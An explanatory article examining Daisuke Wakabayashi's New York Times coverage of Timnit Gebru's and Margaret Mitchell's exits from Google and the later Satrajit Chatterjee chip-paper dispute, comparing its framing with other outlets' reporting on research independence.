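# Daisuke Wakabayashi's reporting on Google's Ethical AI team and the debate over research independence

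## What happened at Google in 2020, and what did Wakabayashi report?

Timnit Gebru is a computer scientist who studies the social harms of artificial intelligence, especially how software can pick up racial and other biases from its data. From 2018 to 2020, she and Margaret Mitchell led Google's Ethical AI team, about a dozen people within Google Brain, the company's most prominent AI research group. In December 2020, Gebru left Google in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, software that learns to produce text from huge collections of writing. She said Google had fired her, while Google said she had resigned. The company dismissed Mitchell in February 2021.

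The two exits contributed to a long debate about research independence, meaning the freedom of company researchers to choose their questions, publish unwelcome findings and keep their jobs. Reporters spread the debate well beyond Google. Cade Metz and Daisuke Wakabayashi wrote the first New York Times story, published on 3 December 2020, the day after Gebru's exit.

Wakabayashi was then the Google reporter for The New York Times. The paper had hired him to cover the company in August 2016, after he had worked at Reuters and The Wall Street Journal, as Roush (2016) reported in *NY Times hires Wakabayashi to cover tech*. He left the beat in 2022, when he moved to Seoul to write about business and economics in Asia, and Nico Grant joined the Times from Bloomberg News to cover Google, according to Talking Biz News. Wakabayashi's best-known work on Google's workforce is a 2018 investigation into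 the $90 million exit package the company gave an executive accused of sexual misconduct. A week after it appeared, more than 20,000 Google employees walked out in protest. His editors cited the investigation in the February 2026 memo that named him Asia business editor, which Roush (2026) printed in *NYTimes taps new Asia editor for biz news desk*.

Gebru was one of them. She had been at Google for two months, according to Simonite's (2021) WIRED article *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*. She joined a discussion of the protest on an internal email list called Brain Women and Allies, where she wrote about "toxic men" and the shortage of women in senior posts. Jeff Dean, who ran Google's AI research, and a human resources representative called her in to talk about it. Two years later, she sent the same list one of the emails that preceded her exit.

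### From the order to withdraw the paper to Mitchell's dismissal

Gebru, Mitchell and three of their colleagues on the Ethical AI team wrote the Stochastic Parrots paper with Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, and one of Bender's students. The paper surveyed known problems with large language models, which Google had by then built into its search engine. It had passed Google's internal pre-publication review, and its authors had submitted it to an academic conference.

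In late November 2020 Megan Kacholia, an executive two levels above Gebru, called her to a video meeting at short notice. Kacholia told her to retract the paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues from it, and gave her until 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. On Thanksgiving Day Gebru's direct manager, Samy Bengio, read her a list of objections aloud, because Kacholia had told him not to send her the document. According to Gebru's memory and her notes from the time, the objections were that the paper treated its topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and they included no specific edits. She wrote a six-page reply asking how she might revise the paper, and sent it to Kacholia the next day. On Monday 30 November Kacholia asked her to confirm that she would either retract the paper or remove the names.

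On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent review for future work. If Google refused, she wrote, she would leave once she'd had time to make sure her team would stay stable. In the other, to Brain Women and Allies, she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop working on diversity documents that changed nothing.

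Kacholia replied on the evening of Wednesday 2 December. She rejected the conditions and wrote, "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects." She explained the haste by citing parts of the email to the staff list, which she called "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru then tweeted that Google had fired her.

Much of the dispute that followed was about the review process. On the morning of 3 December, Dean emailed staff his account. Platformer published it, along with Gebru's email to the list, in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Dean wrote that all papers submitted outside the company must pass review, and that reviewers need two weeks. He said the authors had shared this one a day before the conference deadline and submitted it without waiting for feedback. According to Dean, a team from several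 departments then read the paper and decided it didn't meet Google's standard. Gebru described a longer process in her email. She said she had notified the public relations and policy staff before she began writing, had heard nothing from them in two months except requests for updates, and had sent the draft to more than 30 researchers.

The two accounts are compatible on the order of events. Dean himself wrote that the paper "was approved for submission", so someone at Google had let it through before the order to withdraw it. Gebru's colleagues said that Google applied its review policy "unevenly and discriminatorily", as Healthcare IT News reported in *Google CEO weighs in on AI ethicist's controversial departure*. If they are right, Dean's two-week rule was less firm in practice than it sounds. Managers had also objected to papers before. Google's first research paper on fairness in machine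 learning, in 2016, waited for months while people inside the company debated whether to publish on the subject at all, and researchers told Simonite that people at the company were often nervous about AI papers before release. Authors could usually work through these concerns. Gebru's case is hard to explain as ordinary quality control because she got anonymous objections, a deadline in a holiday week and no chance to revise.

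More than 2,000 Google employees signed a petition that asked the company to explain itself. On 9 December Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, apologised to staff in a memo. About a week later the remaining members of the Ethical AI team wrote to him with demands that included Gebru's reinstatement.

Mitchell believed that racism and sexism had played a part in Gebru's exit, and she wrote a script to pull notes on allegedly discriminatory incidents from her company email. On 20 January 2021 Google said that she had set off a security system and that it had suspended her. Her union said it feared retaliation for her support of Gebru. Google dismissed her on 19 February, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data, as Kahn (2021) reported in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics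 research group*. Days before the dismissal, Google had put its responsible AI groups under a single executive, Marian Croak. Dean announced that the review of Gebru's exit was over and said he regretted that Google had not handled it "with more sensitivity". He also promised researchers firmer guidance on goals and priorities, which a Google source told Simonite meant more input from lawyers and product teams on sensitive or commercial topics. Internal publication review therefore became tighter than it had been when Gebru objected to it.

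### The story of 3 December 2020

Metz and Wakabayashi's story ran under the headline *Google Researcher Says She Was Fired Over Paper Highlighting Bias in A.I.* Google News lists it under both names, among a dozen or so pieces from other outlets, and the differing headlines show how unsettled the cause of Gebru's exit was in those first days. The Times headline gave the paper as the cause. In Megan Rose Dickey's headline, Gebru lost her job "for sending an email", and Rob Copeland's mentioned both a dispute over her work and an "impolitic" email. The Times, like most of its competitors, attributed the claim that she was fired to Gebru, while Zoe Schiffer's headline stated as fact that Google had fired her.

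The headline focused on the paper, but Metz and Wakabayashi opened with a researcher who said that Google had fired her after she criticised its approach to minority hiring and the biases in AI systems. They left the paper out of that sentence and reported the order to withdraw it only well into the story. Both versions have a basis in the events, since Kacholia's order concerned the paper and Gebru's email to the list was largely about hiring and the treatment of women and Black employees. But the headline raises the question of whether a company may suppress its own researchers' findings, while the opening suggests a story about discrimination and what employees may say about their employer.

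The reporters then placed Gebru's exit among Google's other conflicts with its workers. On 2 December, the day she lost her job, the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency that enforces workers' right to organise, had issued a complaint accusing Google of spying on employees and firing them to suppress workplace activism. The comparison was partly fair, because Kacholia had cited Gebru's email to colleagues as a reason for ending her employment immediately. But the organisers' research was not in question, and readers who see Gebru's case mainly as a labour dispute may miss what was particular to it, the power of managers to stop a scientific paper.

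The joint byline doesn't show which reporter wrote which part of the story. This part is close to what Wakabayashi had been writing about since 2018, and Metz covered AI, but that isn't enough to credit this part to Wakabayashi and the passages on language models to Metz. They also share the story's framing, which is what it presents as the main issue through its headline, opening, sources and comparisons. Editors also shape the framing, especially the headline.

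Metz and Wakabayashi ended their story with Julien Cornebise, a researcher outside the dispute. He told them that some large technology companies "only support ethics and fairness and other A.I.-for-social-good causes" for as long as the good publicity outweighs the extra scrutiny. This is the charge of ethics washing, that companies use ethics teams or principles to improve their image without letting them constrain the business. Cornebise was generalising from a single case, one day old, in which the company had yet to give a full account. His remark was an interpretation, and the story doesn't test it against evidence such as the occasions when the Ethical AI team did change a Google product. Simonite describes how the team got gendered pronouns removed from Gmail's suggested replies and helped persuade Google to restrict its face-recognition service. But the end of a news story is a prominent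 place, and an academic paper, *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* (2025), still quotes the remark in a case study of ethics research at Google.

Metz and Wakabayashi appear to have combined Gebru's two emails into a single message, sent on the Tuesday to a group that included Google employees, with both her complaints about hiring and her conditions for staying. Simonite describes two separate emails, and the documents support his account. The text Platformer published contains no conditions and does not mention resigning. In his message to staff, Dean also discusses the demands Gebru sent in response to the decision on her paper separately from the email that "hundreds of you received". The Times does not appear to have corrected the story.

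The mistake is understandable. The reporters were writing within a day of the events, and Gebru could not look up what she had sent because Google had cut off her access to her account. But the distinction matters because Google used the two emails differently. The claim that she resigned rests entirely on her message to Kacholia, while Kacholia gave the message to the list as part of the reason for ending her employment that same evening. The merged version makes Gebru seem to have issued an ultimatum in front of her colleagues, when she had put her terms privately to Kacholia. Readers of that version also cannot tell that Google used a complaint about diversity to bring forward a departure that was supposed to depend on how it handled a paper.

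### The story of 9 December 2020

Wakabayashi had the only byline on the Times story about Pichai's memo, *Google Chief Apologizes for A.I. Researcher's Dismissal*. By then, choosing between "dismissal" and "resignation" had become a way of taking sides. The headline used "dismissal", which was Gebru's version, while Wakabayashi's text said "hastened the resignation", which was closer to Google's.

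In his memo, Pichai described the exit as neither a firing nor a resignation, as NDTV noted. He wrote that the company had to accept responsibility for the unhappy departure of a Black woman who was a prominent leader with "immense talent". Alabama Public Radio ran NPR's report under a headline that called the exit an "ouster", *Google CEO Apologizes, Vows To Restore Trust After Black Scientist's Ouster* (2020).

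"Hastened the resignation" fits the correspondence better than the other terms used. Gebru had written that she would leave if Google refused her conditions. Google refused them, and Kacholia told her that her employment should end "faster". But the phrase omits that Gebru had proposed to leave later, after a handover, and that Google chose the date and cited her conduct as a reason. An employee who learns by email that her job ends that night has some grounds to call it a dismissal. The evidence supports describing the event as a conditional offer to resign that Google turned into an immediate termination, which neither side's one-word description fully covers.

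Someone who read only the headline would also think that Google had conceded more in its apology than it had. Pichai said he was sorry about the doubts that Gebru's departure had "seeded" in the company. He promised to examine how Google could have "led a more respectful process", with de-escalation strategies among the possible remedies. He was apologizing for the manner of her exit and its effect on staff. He did not concede that Google had dismissed her, and he left open whether managers had been right to order the paper withdrawn. Reporters at large newspapers seldom write their own headlines, so the overstatement is better attributed to the Times than to Wakabayashi.

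### Which stories are his

Wakabayashi wrote or co-wrote three Times stories about Google's AI researchers. He wrote the 3 December 2020 story with Metz, who is listed first, and the 9 December story alone. He also worked with Metz on a 2022 story about another researcher whom Google had dismissed.

Later writers often cite "the Times" on this subject without naming a reporter, and some of the articles they mean are by Metz alone. These include the long March 2021 feature on bias in AI, which returned to Gebru's case, and the 2023 interview in which Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, explained why he had left Google to speak freely about the technology's dangers. Wakabayashi had been in Seoul since 2022. *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?* places Hinton's remarks to the Times close to Cornebise's, as parts of one story about Google.

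## How did his coverage differ from Karen Hao's and Tom Simonite's?

Karen Hao of MIT Technology Review and Tom Simonite of WIRED covered the same events for readers especially interested in technology. Hao explained the Stochastic Parrots paper's argument and later looked at who pays for AI research. Simonite reconstructed how Google had treated the paper and the two women who led the Ethical AI team. The Times story of 3 December 2020 was mostly about a conflict between Google and its employees.

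Some of the difference comes from format, since Metz and Wakabayashi had a day to report a breaking story, while Hao's main article is an explainer and Simonite's is a magazine feature published six months later. Hao and Simonite also wrote quick news stories at the start, which make a fairer comparison. Mind Matters' *Google's Leading AI Ethics Researcher Fired, Amid Controversy* (2020) quotes a passage of Hao's that relies on Gebru's own announcement, much as the Times did. The closest counterpart to Simonite's feature is The New York Times' *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?* (2021), which Metz wrote without Wakabayashi. Its sentence on why Gebru said she lost her job is nearly the same as the opening of the December story, but Metz added "with a research paper".

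### What the paper argued

Metz and Wakabayashi told readers little about what the paper said, though the Times had seen the paper by 3 December. In two short paragraphs, they wrote that it found flaws in a new kind of language technology, and that systems that learn from huge amounts of text may reproduce the biased and hateful language in that text.

Hao got her copy from Bender, who asked her not to publish it because the authors didn't want an early draft to circulate. The next day, Hao set out the paper's arguments under four risks in MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*.

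The first was the environmental impact and financial cost of training. Hao cited a 2019 study by Emma Strubell and colleagues, who estimated that training one language model with neural architecture search, an automated method that tries out many designs, would have emitted some 626,000 pounds of carbon dioxide, roughly as much as five typical cars in the United States give off from manufacture to scrapyard. Their estimate for a version of BERT, the language model used in Google's search engine, was 1,438 pounds, nearly as much as a round-trip flight between New York and San Francisco. Hao called these figures minimums, the emissions from training a model once. That description suits the BERT figure better than the larger one, which covers a whole search rather than an ordinary training run. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" also raises a concern about fairness, since wealthy organisations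 benefit most from such models and climate change hits marginalised communities hardest.

The second risk Hao described was the training data. Developers collect whatever text they can find online, including racist and sexist text. A model trained on it will also miss the newer vocabulary of movements such as MeToo and Black Lives Matter, and the norms of people who write little on the internet. The collections are too large for anyone to check properly. The published version, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which came out the following March, explains why size doesn't make the data representative. OpenAI's GPT-2, for instance, learned from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men.

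"Misdirected research effort" came next. Companies keep investing in models that manipulate language more accurately because they can make money from them. As a result, less work goes into systems that might understand language or that need only small, carefully chosen data sets. Hao wrote that most AI researchers agreed that large language models don't understand language. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", as published, argues for this point without claiming a consensus. Its grounds are that the models see only the form of language during training and that they did well on some tests by exploiting accidental clues.

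Finally, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warns that fluent text fools people. Someone could use a model to produce misinformation about an election, and a fluent translation can hide a serious error. In 2017 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them", and police arrested him. Bender and colleagues call a language model a "stochastic parrot" because it strings words together by probability, "without any reference to meaning".

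Hao's summary is faithful to the published version, though she left out most of the recommendations. "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" asks developers to collect only as much data as they can afford to document, to imagine in advance how a project might fail, and to consult the people it could harm.

She also tested Dean's complaint that the paper "ignored too much relevant research" on making models more efficient and less biased. In draft, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" had 128 references and mentioned several such efforts, but argued that they weren't enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google AI researcher in Montreal, had written on Twitter that the company checked his submissions for sensitive material, "never for the quality of the literature review". Metz and Wakabayashi reported Dean's point about bias without any reply, although they could have checked it against the paper.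 Hao's reading couldn't settle whether the paper treated the newer research adequately, but unlike the Times report, it gave readers some means of judging whether Google had a scientific reason to stop the paper.

The Times's short summary also made the paper look like a study of bias alone. Wakabayashi and Metz kept to that description in 2022, when they opened a story by recalling two researchers "who criticized the biases built into artificial intelligence systems", as reproduced in Slashdot's *Another Firing Among Google's AI Brain Trust, and More Discord*. But the paper also suggested that the field should stop building ever larger models. This was more awkward for Google, because a company can more easily admit that its systems are biased and promise to fix them than accept that it should stop building larger ones.

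### The order to withdraw the paper

The differences are clearest in the three reporters' accounts of Kacholia's order. Metz and Wakabayashi gave it one sentence, attributing it to "a Google manager". They didn't name her, give the deadline or mention that the paper had already passed a review. They did interview Gebru, who said she was most upset by the managers' refusal to discuss their reasons. A same-day story could include more, as the Los Angeles Times' *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020) did. It named Kacholia and described the order in its second paragraph, as part of "about a week of wrangling".

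In her explainer, Hao showed why Google might dislike the paper but didn't describe what the company had ordered Gebru to do. She wrote only of a "conflict" over the paper, and both Gebru and Google had declined to comment beyond their social media posts.

On 16 December, Hao published a long interview with Gebru in MIT Technology Review. Gebru said she had cried in the meeting with Kacholia. She was tired of fighting about diversity and had hoped to at least get her research done: "And now you're coming for my work." She said Google's public relations and policy staff had "watered down" her team's results before, so she had expected another negotiation over wording. This is the fullest account of how Gebru felt about the order. But Google declined to comment on the interview, and Gebru could only guess at what the managers intended.

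Simonite showed how the order fitted into the paper's history inside Google. Dean had known about the paper since October, when he told Gebru that he "would definitely learn from reading it". Marian Croak, who then sat on a Google panel that reviewed sensitive technology, had asked for a copy. According to Gebru, Kacholia then told her that product leaders and others had found the paper unacceptable. One objection that Bengio read aloud was that Google had engineered all its uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. Gebru called her reply "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google", because she didn't know whom she was answering. Google attributed the secrecy to managers' fear that she would spread their feedback around the company.

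The Times reported that a manager had made a demand and an employee had resisted it, while Simonite reported that a paper had gone through the normal review and that people outside the review had then overruled the outcome. Simonite's account is more useful for judging research independence, because review gives researchers little protection if managers can set aside the result.

The order also affected the published paper's byline. In December, Bender had asked Hao not to name the Google co-authors, for fear of repercussions. The byline in March 2021 lists Bender, Gebru, Bender's student Angelina McMillan-Major and "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether", a joke name for Mitchell, whom Google had dismissed by then. Bender (2021) also credited Mitchell, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran, Mark Díaz and Ben Hutchinson in *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, her slides for a talk that September. The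 last three, all Google researchers, are missing from the byline.

### Who stopped the paper, and why?

After six months, Simonite still could not establish who had decided to stop the paper or why. He also could not explain why Google removed Gebru so abruptly when the bad publicity was easy to foresee. He said so plainly and set out the explanations people had given him.

Dean maintained that the paper fell short, although the conference's reviewers later accepted it. Gebru and others thought Google was protecting a technology with commercial potential. An employee with experience of the review process told Simonite that resistance grew "the closer the research started getting to search and ads". Still others suspected a turf battle in which Google's other responsible AI groups felt Gebru's team was intruding on their work.

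The remark about search and ads is the best-known evidence for the commercial explanation, but it comes from one anonymous employee and describes a general pattern without showing that the pattern led to this order. Simonite found a similar case. Nicholas Carlini, another Google researcher, complained in an internal email that company lawyers had changed a paper on large language models after Gebru's exit. According to the email, they had played down the problems the paper reported and removed references to Google's own technology. The evidence for a turf battle is thinner. In September 2020, 40 employees met to discuss the future of language models. Two other responsible AI teams attended, but Gebru's wasn't invited. That suggests rivalry or neglect, but it doesn't connect either team to the order. Gebru told Hao, "I don't think the end result was just about this paper."

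Simonite also interviewed a Google researcher who called Gebru's behaviour "very far outside the norm", and he described an argument on an internal mailing list that had made some colleagues wary of her. The Times story of 3 December has nothing like this. *Stochastic parrots*, a June 2021 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, still described Simonite's feature as drawing mainly on Gebru's and Mitchell's side. This is a fair description of the feature's account of the order, which relies on Gebru's memory and notes. The feature covers Dean's side of the dispute only through his emails and an interview with another outlet. The post did not side with Google, however, and called the paper so bland that there seemed to be no good reason to block it.

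### Labour disputes and research money

In those first days, the Times differed by reaching a general readership and by covering Google's troubles with its workers. Metz and Wakabayashi described the federal labour complaint, new limits on what employees could discuss at work, and the departure of Black employees from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase over their treatment there. Mutale Nkonde, a fellow at Stanford, told them that Black women who wanted to work in the field "are not welcome in Silicon Valley". Hao's explainer has no labour history. Simonite covered the 2018 walkout and the protests against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage, but not until June 2021.

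Gebru also connected her exit to labour rights. In her interview with MIT Technology Review, she called it "a confluence of so many issues", including research censorship and labour rights. She complained that Google gave people accused of gross misconduct $80 million and "a nice little exit". She appears to have meant the kind of payment that Wakabayashi helped expose in 2018. He therefore had good reason to include the labour context, which few reporters knew as well as he did, but it left less space in the story for the paper and the order to withdraw it.

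On research independence, the Times story warned of a "chilling effect" on Black tech workers and on researchers who had left universities for well-paid jobs in Silicon Valley. Bender used the same phrase to Hao about AI ethics research as a whole, because so many leading experts work for large companies. As remedies, Gebru suggested whistleblower and labour protection for company researchers, and more funding from sources other than corporations and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. She did not oppose companies having ethics researchers. She also rejected a simple contrast between industry and universities, since people move between them and she had found the same racism and sexism in both.

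Hao (2021), in *Inside the fight to reclaim AI from Big Tech's control*, examined how the industry funds AI research. Google's advertising had brought in more than $140 billion the year before, and its parent company was spending hundreds of millions a year on the AI lab DeepMind. Hao reported that large technology companies had also become major funders of university AI research and heavily influenced its priorities, and that many scientists had moved to the companies or held posts at both a company and a university. If so, a researcher who leaves Google for a university may still depend on the industry's money. The Times story treats Gebru's case as a conflict inside one company and doesn't raise this problem.

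Simonite gave the most detail on what researchers could achieve inside a company. The Ethical AI team developed Model Cards, short descriptions of where an algorithm works well and where it fails, and Google's cloud division adopted them. But product teams often had no engineers to spare for such work, and Mitchell sometimes wrote the code herself. Simonite also reported that in April 2021, founding editors of a new AI ethics journal called on industry researchers to disclose who had vetted their work and how. Gebru had asked Google for much the same information about her own paper.

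## Was the framing fair to Google and to the researchers?

Google's defence in December 2020 consisted of three claims by Dean: Gebru had resigned, her paper ignored relevant research, and its authors had not given reviewers enough time. In their story of 3 December, Metz and Wakabayashi reported the first claim and part of the second, but not the third.

### Dean's defence

Wakabayashi's coverage handled Gebru's departure well. It attributed the word "fired" to Gebru, quoted Dean's statement that Google respected "her decision to resign", and noted that she had said she would leave if the company didn't explain itself. Readers could see why Google called it a resignation, and Fortune (2020) described the exchange in much the same way. Gebru's supporters rejected the word "resignation". In *Google's targeted firing of Timnit Gebru*, a newsletter by Google workers, alphabetworkers wrote that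 Google's human resources staff had presumably expected the exit to pass as "just an ordinary departure".

Metz and Wakabayashi reported Dean's point about bias but not the one about efficiency. They had also left out the paper's argument about energy use, so their readers didn't learn that the two sides disagreed about it. Gebru's defenders answered Dean partly by questioning Google's motives. Critics pointed out in Columbia Journalism Review's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020) that the paper criticised the algorithms behind Google's core business. One of the paper's conclusions was that relying on "datasets too large to document is inherently risky". This gives Google a reason to dislike the paper, but it doesn't answer Dean's point that the paper missed relevant research.

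The third omission, Dean's complaint that reviewers got one day instead of two weeks, is the hardest to defend, because it was Google's main procedural argument and was in the same staff email that the reporters quoted. But the reporters also left out the best reply to that complaint, Dean's admission that someone at Google had approved the paper for submission, so the omissions hurt both sides. Employees saw at once that the procedure was important. Hundreds of them signed an open letter that called the affair "unprecedented research censorship", as KUNC reported in *Google Employees Say Scientist's Ouster Was 'Unprecedented Research Censorship'* (2020). Two weeks later, a group of Google's AI researchers asked the company to take Kacholia out of their reporting chain. "We have lost trust in her as a leader," they wrote, according to Fortune (2020).

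Google has better grounds to complain about the passages around these facts. Metz and Wakabayashi wrote that the company "painted itself" as dedicated to ethical AI but was "often reluctant to publicly acknowledge flaws in its own systems". They gave this as their own judgment, with no source or example. Both outside experts they quoted, Nkonde and Cornebise, sided with Gebru. The reporters may have had trouble finding anyone who would defend Google on the record that day, and the company's own spokesman declined to comment. But they chose to include the remark about Google's reluctance, and one example would have made it much fairer.

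### From "said she was fired" to "Google fired"

The Times's wording changed over the next year and a half. In the first story, Gebru "said she was fired". Six days later Wakabayashi wrote that Google had hastened her resignation. In March 2021 Metz wrote that she "was pushed out of the company without a clear explanation", and he still attributed the word "fired" to her. In May 2022, in a story about another researcher, Wakabayashi and Metz wrote without attribution that "Google fired one of the leaders of its Ethical A.I. team".

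The change seems more likely to have come from summarising a complicated event that was no longer the reporters' subject than from new evidence. The most important document, Kacholia's email, had been partly public since the night Gebru posted extracts from it, and in June 2021 Google still maintained that she had resigned. "Fired" is a defensible word for what happened, but Google disputed it, and the reporters didn't mention that in the 2022 story. "Pushed out" would have been accurate without taking Gebru's side on the disputed point.

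The 2022 summary was also unfair to Gebru. Wakabayashi and Metz wrote that before Google fired her, she "was seeking permission to publish" her paper. She had already received permission. The mistake makes Google's reversal of its own decision look like an ordinary refusal.

### Did anyone object to Wakabayashi's stories?

Google, Gebru, Mitchell and Bender do not appear to have objected publicly to any of Wakabayashi's three stories. Mathew Ingram collected reactions to Gebru's exit for Columbia Journalism Review, a magazine about the press where complaints about coverage would naturally appear. All the criticism he reported was of Google.

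According to the headline on Wakabayashi's story of 9 December, Pichai had apologised for Gebru's "dismissal". Gebru read Pichai's memo differently. She wrote that he was sorry "for how it played out" and not for what Google had done to her. She also objected to his mention of "de-escalation strategies", which she thought painted her as an "angry Black woman". By her reading the headline was wrong, but she was criticising Pichai rather than the article.

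Gebru did criticise the Times over an article on large language models that Steven Johnson, not Wakabayashi, wrote for The New York Times Magazine in April 2022. When the journalist Julia Angwin asked her about it in The Markup's *Building Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Gebru said Johnson had talked to executives at AI start-ups and treated the models as "some magical intelligent being", when the press should be a check on the industry's power. Bender had spent a weekend writing a point-by-point response to the same article. Johnson replied on Twitter that taking the models seriously was "not just 'AI hype'".

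Gebru and Bender were willing to criticise the Times in public, so their silence about Wakabayashi suggests they had no serious objection to his reporting. But people have less reason to correct stories that are broadly sympathetic to them. Google's silence is even weaker evidence, since companies often complain to editors in private.

### The story of 2 May 2022

Wakabayashi and Metz were the first to report that Google had fired Satrajit Chatterjee, an engineer with a doctorate from Berkeley who had worked at Intel. Their New York Times story, *Another Firing Among Google’s A.I. Brain Trust, and More Discord* (2022), begins with Google's dismissal of two researchers who had criticised bias in AI, then introduces Chatterjee as someone who had questioned a Google paper on chip design.

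That paper had appeared in the journal Nature in June 2021. Two Google computer scientists, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, were its lead authors, and Dean was one of about 20 co-authors. They reported that an AI system could design parts of a computer chip faster and better than people could. Google had released an earlier version in 2020, and around that time it asked Chatterjee to find out whether it could sell or license the method. He expressed doubts in an internal email. According to people familiar with the matter, Google then removed two authors who shared his concerns from the version it sent to Nature.

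Google allowed Chatterjee and a few colleagues to write a rebuttal, but an internal committee rejected it months after they submitted it. The researchers said they wanted to take the matter to Pichai and the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company. They argued that the rejection broke Google's AI principles, which commit the company to "high standards of scientific excellence". Google fired Chatterjee soon afterwards, in March 2022. The company told the Times that it had "terminated" him "with cause" but would not say what the cause was. Zoubin Ghahramani, a vice president at Google Research, said that the company had "thoroughly vetted" the Nature paper and that the rebuttal "did not meet our standards for publication".

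Goldie gave a very different account, saying Chatterjee had asked to manage the project in 2019 and that she and Mirhoseini had turned him down. When he later criticised their work, she said, he couldn't back up his complaints and ignored the evidence they showed him. She accused him of "a campaign of misinformation against me and Azalia for over two years now". His lawyer, Laurie Burgess, answered that some of the paper's authors were defaming him to shut down scientific discussion, and accused Dean of suppressing data that didn't support his own hypothesis. Dean did not respond to the reporters.

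The story includes both sides, but it introduces Chatterjee as a dissenting scientist and mentions Goldie's accusation only well past the middle. Reuters put the accusation first in its follow-up report, which Inquirer published as *Google faces internal battle over AI research on speeding chip design* (2022). It opens by reporting that Google fired a manager after colleagues whose research he had tried to discredit "accused him of harassing behavior". Burgess denied this too. WIRED later published its own article about Chatterjee's conduct.

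Neither opening is neutral. Google had refused to say why it fired Chatterjee, so the Times had no proof that the reason was his criticism, and Reuters had no proof that it was harassment. Reuters also relied on what Goldie had told the Times, but her words as published there were about misinformation and did not include "harass". The Times had some grounds for its choice, because four people had said the dismissal came soon after the rebuttal was refused. But those four were anonymous, while Goldie spoke on the record. She and Mirhoseini had the most to lose from the comparison with Gebru, which put them on the company's side of the dispute and cast Chatterjee as the silenced researcher.

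### Were the cases alike?

Gebru and Chatterjee both worked on papers that Google didn't want published, and both lost their jobs soon after challenging the decision. Their cases are similar enough to compare, but Mitchell's fits poorly because Google said it dismissed her for her handling of company files, not for a paper.

Google also handled the two papers differently: it withdrew its approval of Gebru's paper based on anonymous objections, while a committee considered Chatterjee's paper for months and never approved it. Wakabayashi and Metz made the two cases look more alike than they were by writing that Gebru had been "seeking permission".

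Gebru studied the harm that AI systems do to people outside the company, while Chatterjee was testing whether a product worked as well as Google said it did. Both kinds of research can produce unwelcome findings, and research independence means little unless it covers both, but the motives for suppressing the findings may differ. Race and sex also played different roles in the two disputes. Gebru's supporters believed that Google had mistreated a Black woman who spoke up about discrimination. In the chip dispute, two women said that a male colleague had spent years trying to discredit them.

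Wakabayashi and Metz put a better link between the cases in the middle of the story. After Gebru's exit, Dean, Google's head of AI, had said that a publishing approval process was necessary. Some Google researchers believed that the Nature paper, which Dean co-wrote, had not gone through that process. Goldie and Google replied that the changes from the earlier version were too small to need full approval. If the researchers were right, Google had enforced its rules against a paper its managers disliked and relaxed them for Dean's. This would have made a stronger opening than two researchers' criticism of bias, because it concerns the same executive and the same internal review process.

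### Chatterjee's lawsuit

Chatterjee sued Google on 6 May 2022, four days after the Times story. In his *Verified First Amended Complaint for Damages and Demand for Jury Trial* (2023), filed the following February, he went much further than the Times had and accused Google of fraud. According to him, Google was discussing a cloud computing deal worth about $120 million with a maker of chip-design software, and an exaggerated paper could have frightened the software maker into signing. He said he had warned his superiors and told them he would go to Pichai and the board, and that Google then fired him.

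Some of his evidence is specific. His team concluded in summer 2020 that commercial design tools were competitive with Google's method. He alleged that Google's researchers had adjusted their own system for each chip design but run the rival tools on default settings, and had counted it as a win when a rival tool failed to finish. Other evidence is ambiguous, such as a September 2020 email he quoted, in which Goldie wrote that they had no evidence either way on whether the method worked beyond Google's own AI chips. He took it as proof that she knew the claims were inflated, but she added that "it seems safest not to make claims either way", which sounds more like caution than fraud.

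His legal case was also narrower than readers might assume from the comparison with Gebru. He sued over his dismissal, under laws that protect employees who report suspected lawbreaking, and said explicitly that he was not treating Google's refusal to publish his work as retaliation. Those laws would help a researcher who believes a paper is fraudulent, but they offer much less to someone like Gebru, whose findings were unwelcome and who wasn't reporting a crime.

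Google argued that the dispute was "a disagreement between scientists over the better way to design computer chips". Judge Frederick Chung disagreed in a tentative ruling in July 2023, described in Bloomberg's *Fired Google AI Engineer’s Whistleblower Lawsuit Moves Ahead* (2023). He wrote that Google's argument assumed an internal personnel matter could never also be a report of unlawful conduct. He let the whistleblower and wrongful termination claims proceed, though Google had already won the dismissal of others. At that stage a judge decides only whether the allegations, if true, would support a valid claim. The two sides settled in May 2024, so no court decided why Google had fired Chatterjee.

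Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean gave their fullest reply in *That Chip Has Sailed* in November 2024. They wrote that Chatterjee had told a Google investigator that he suspected fraud but "did not have evidence to support his suspicion". This weakens the fraud allegation considerably, although it comes from his opponents' account of an internal interview. They also wrote that the committee that rejected the rebuttal was independent and had found that the rebuttal's experiments didn't support its conclusions. Chatterjee had alleged that people who reported to Dean led the committee. If that is true, the committee was less independent than they claimed, whatever the quality of the rebuttal.

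### The dispute over the chip paper

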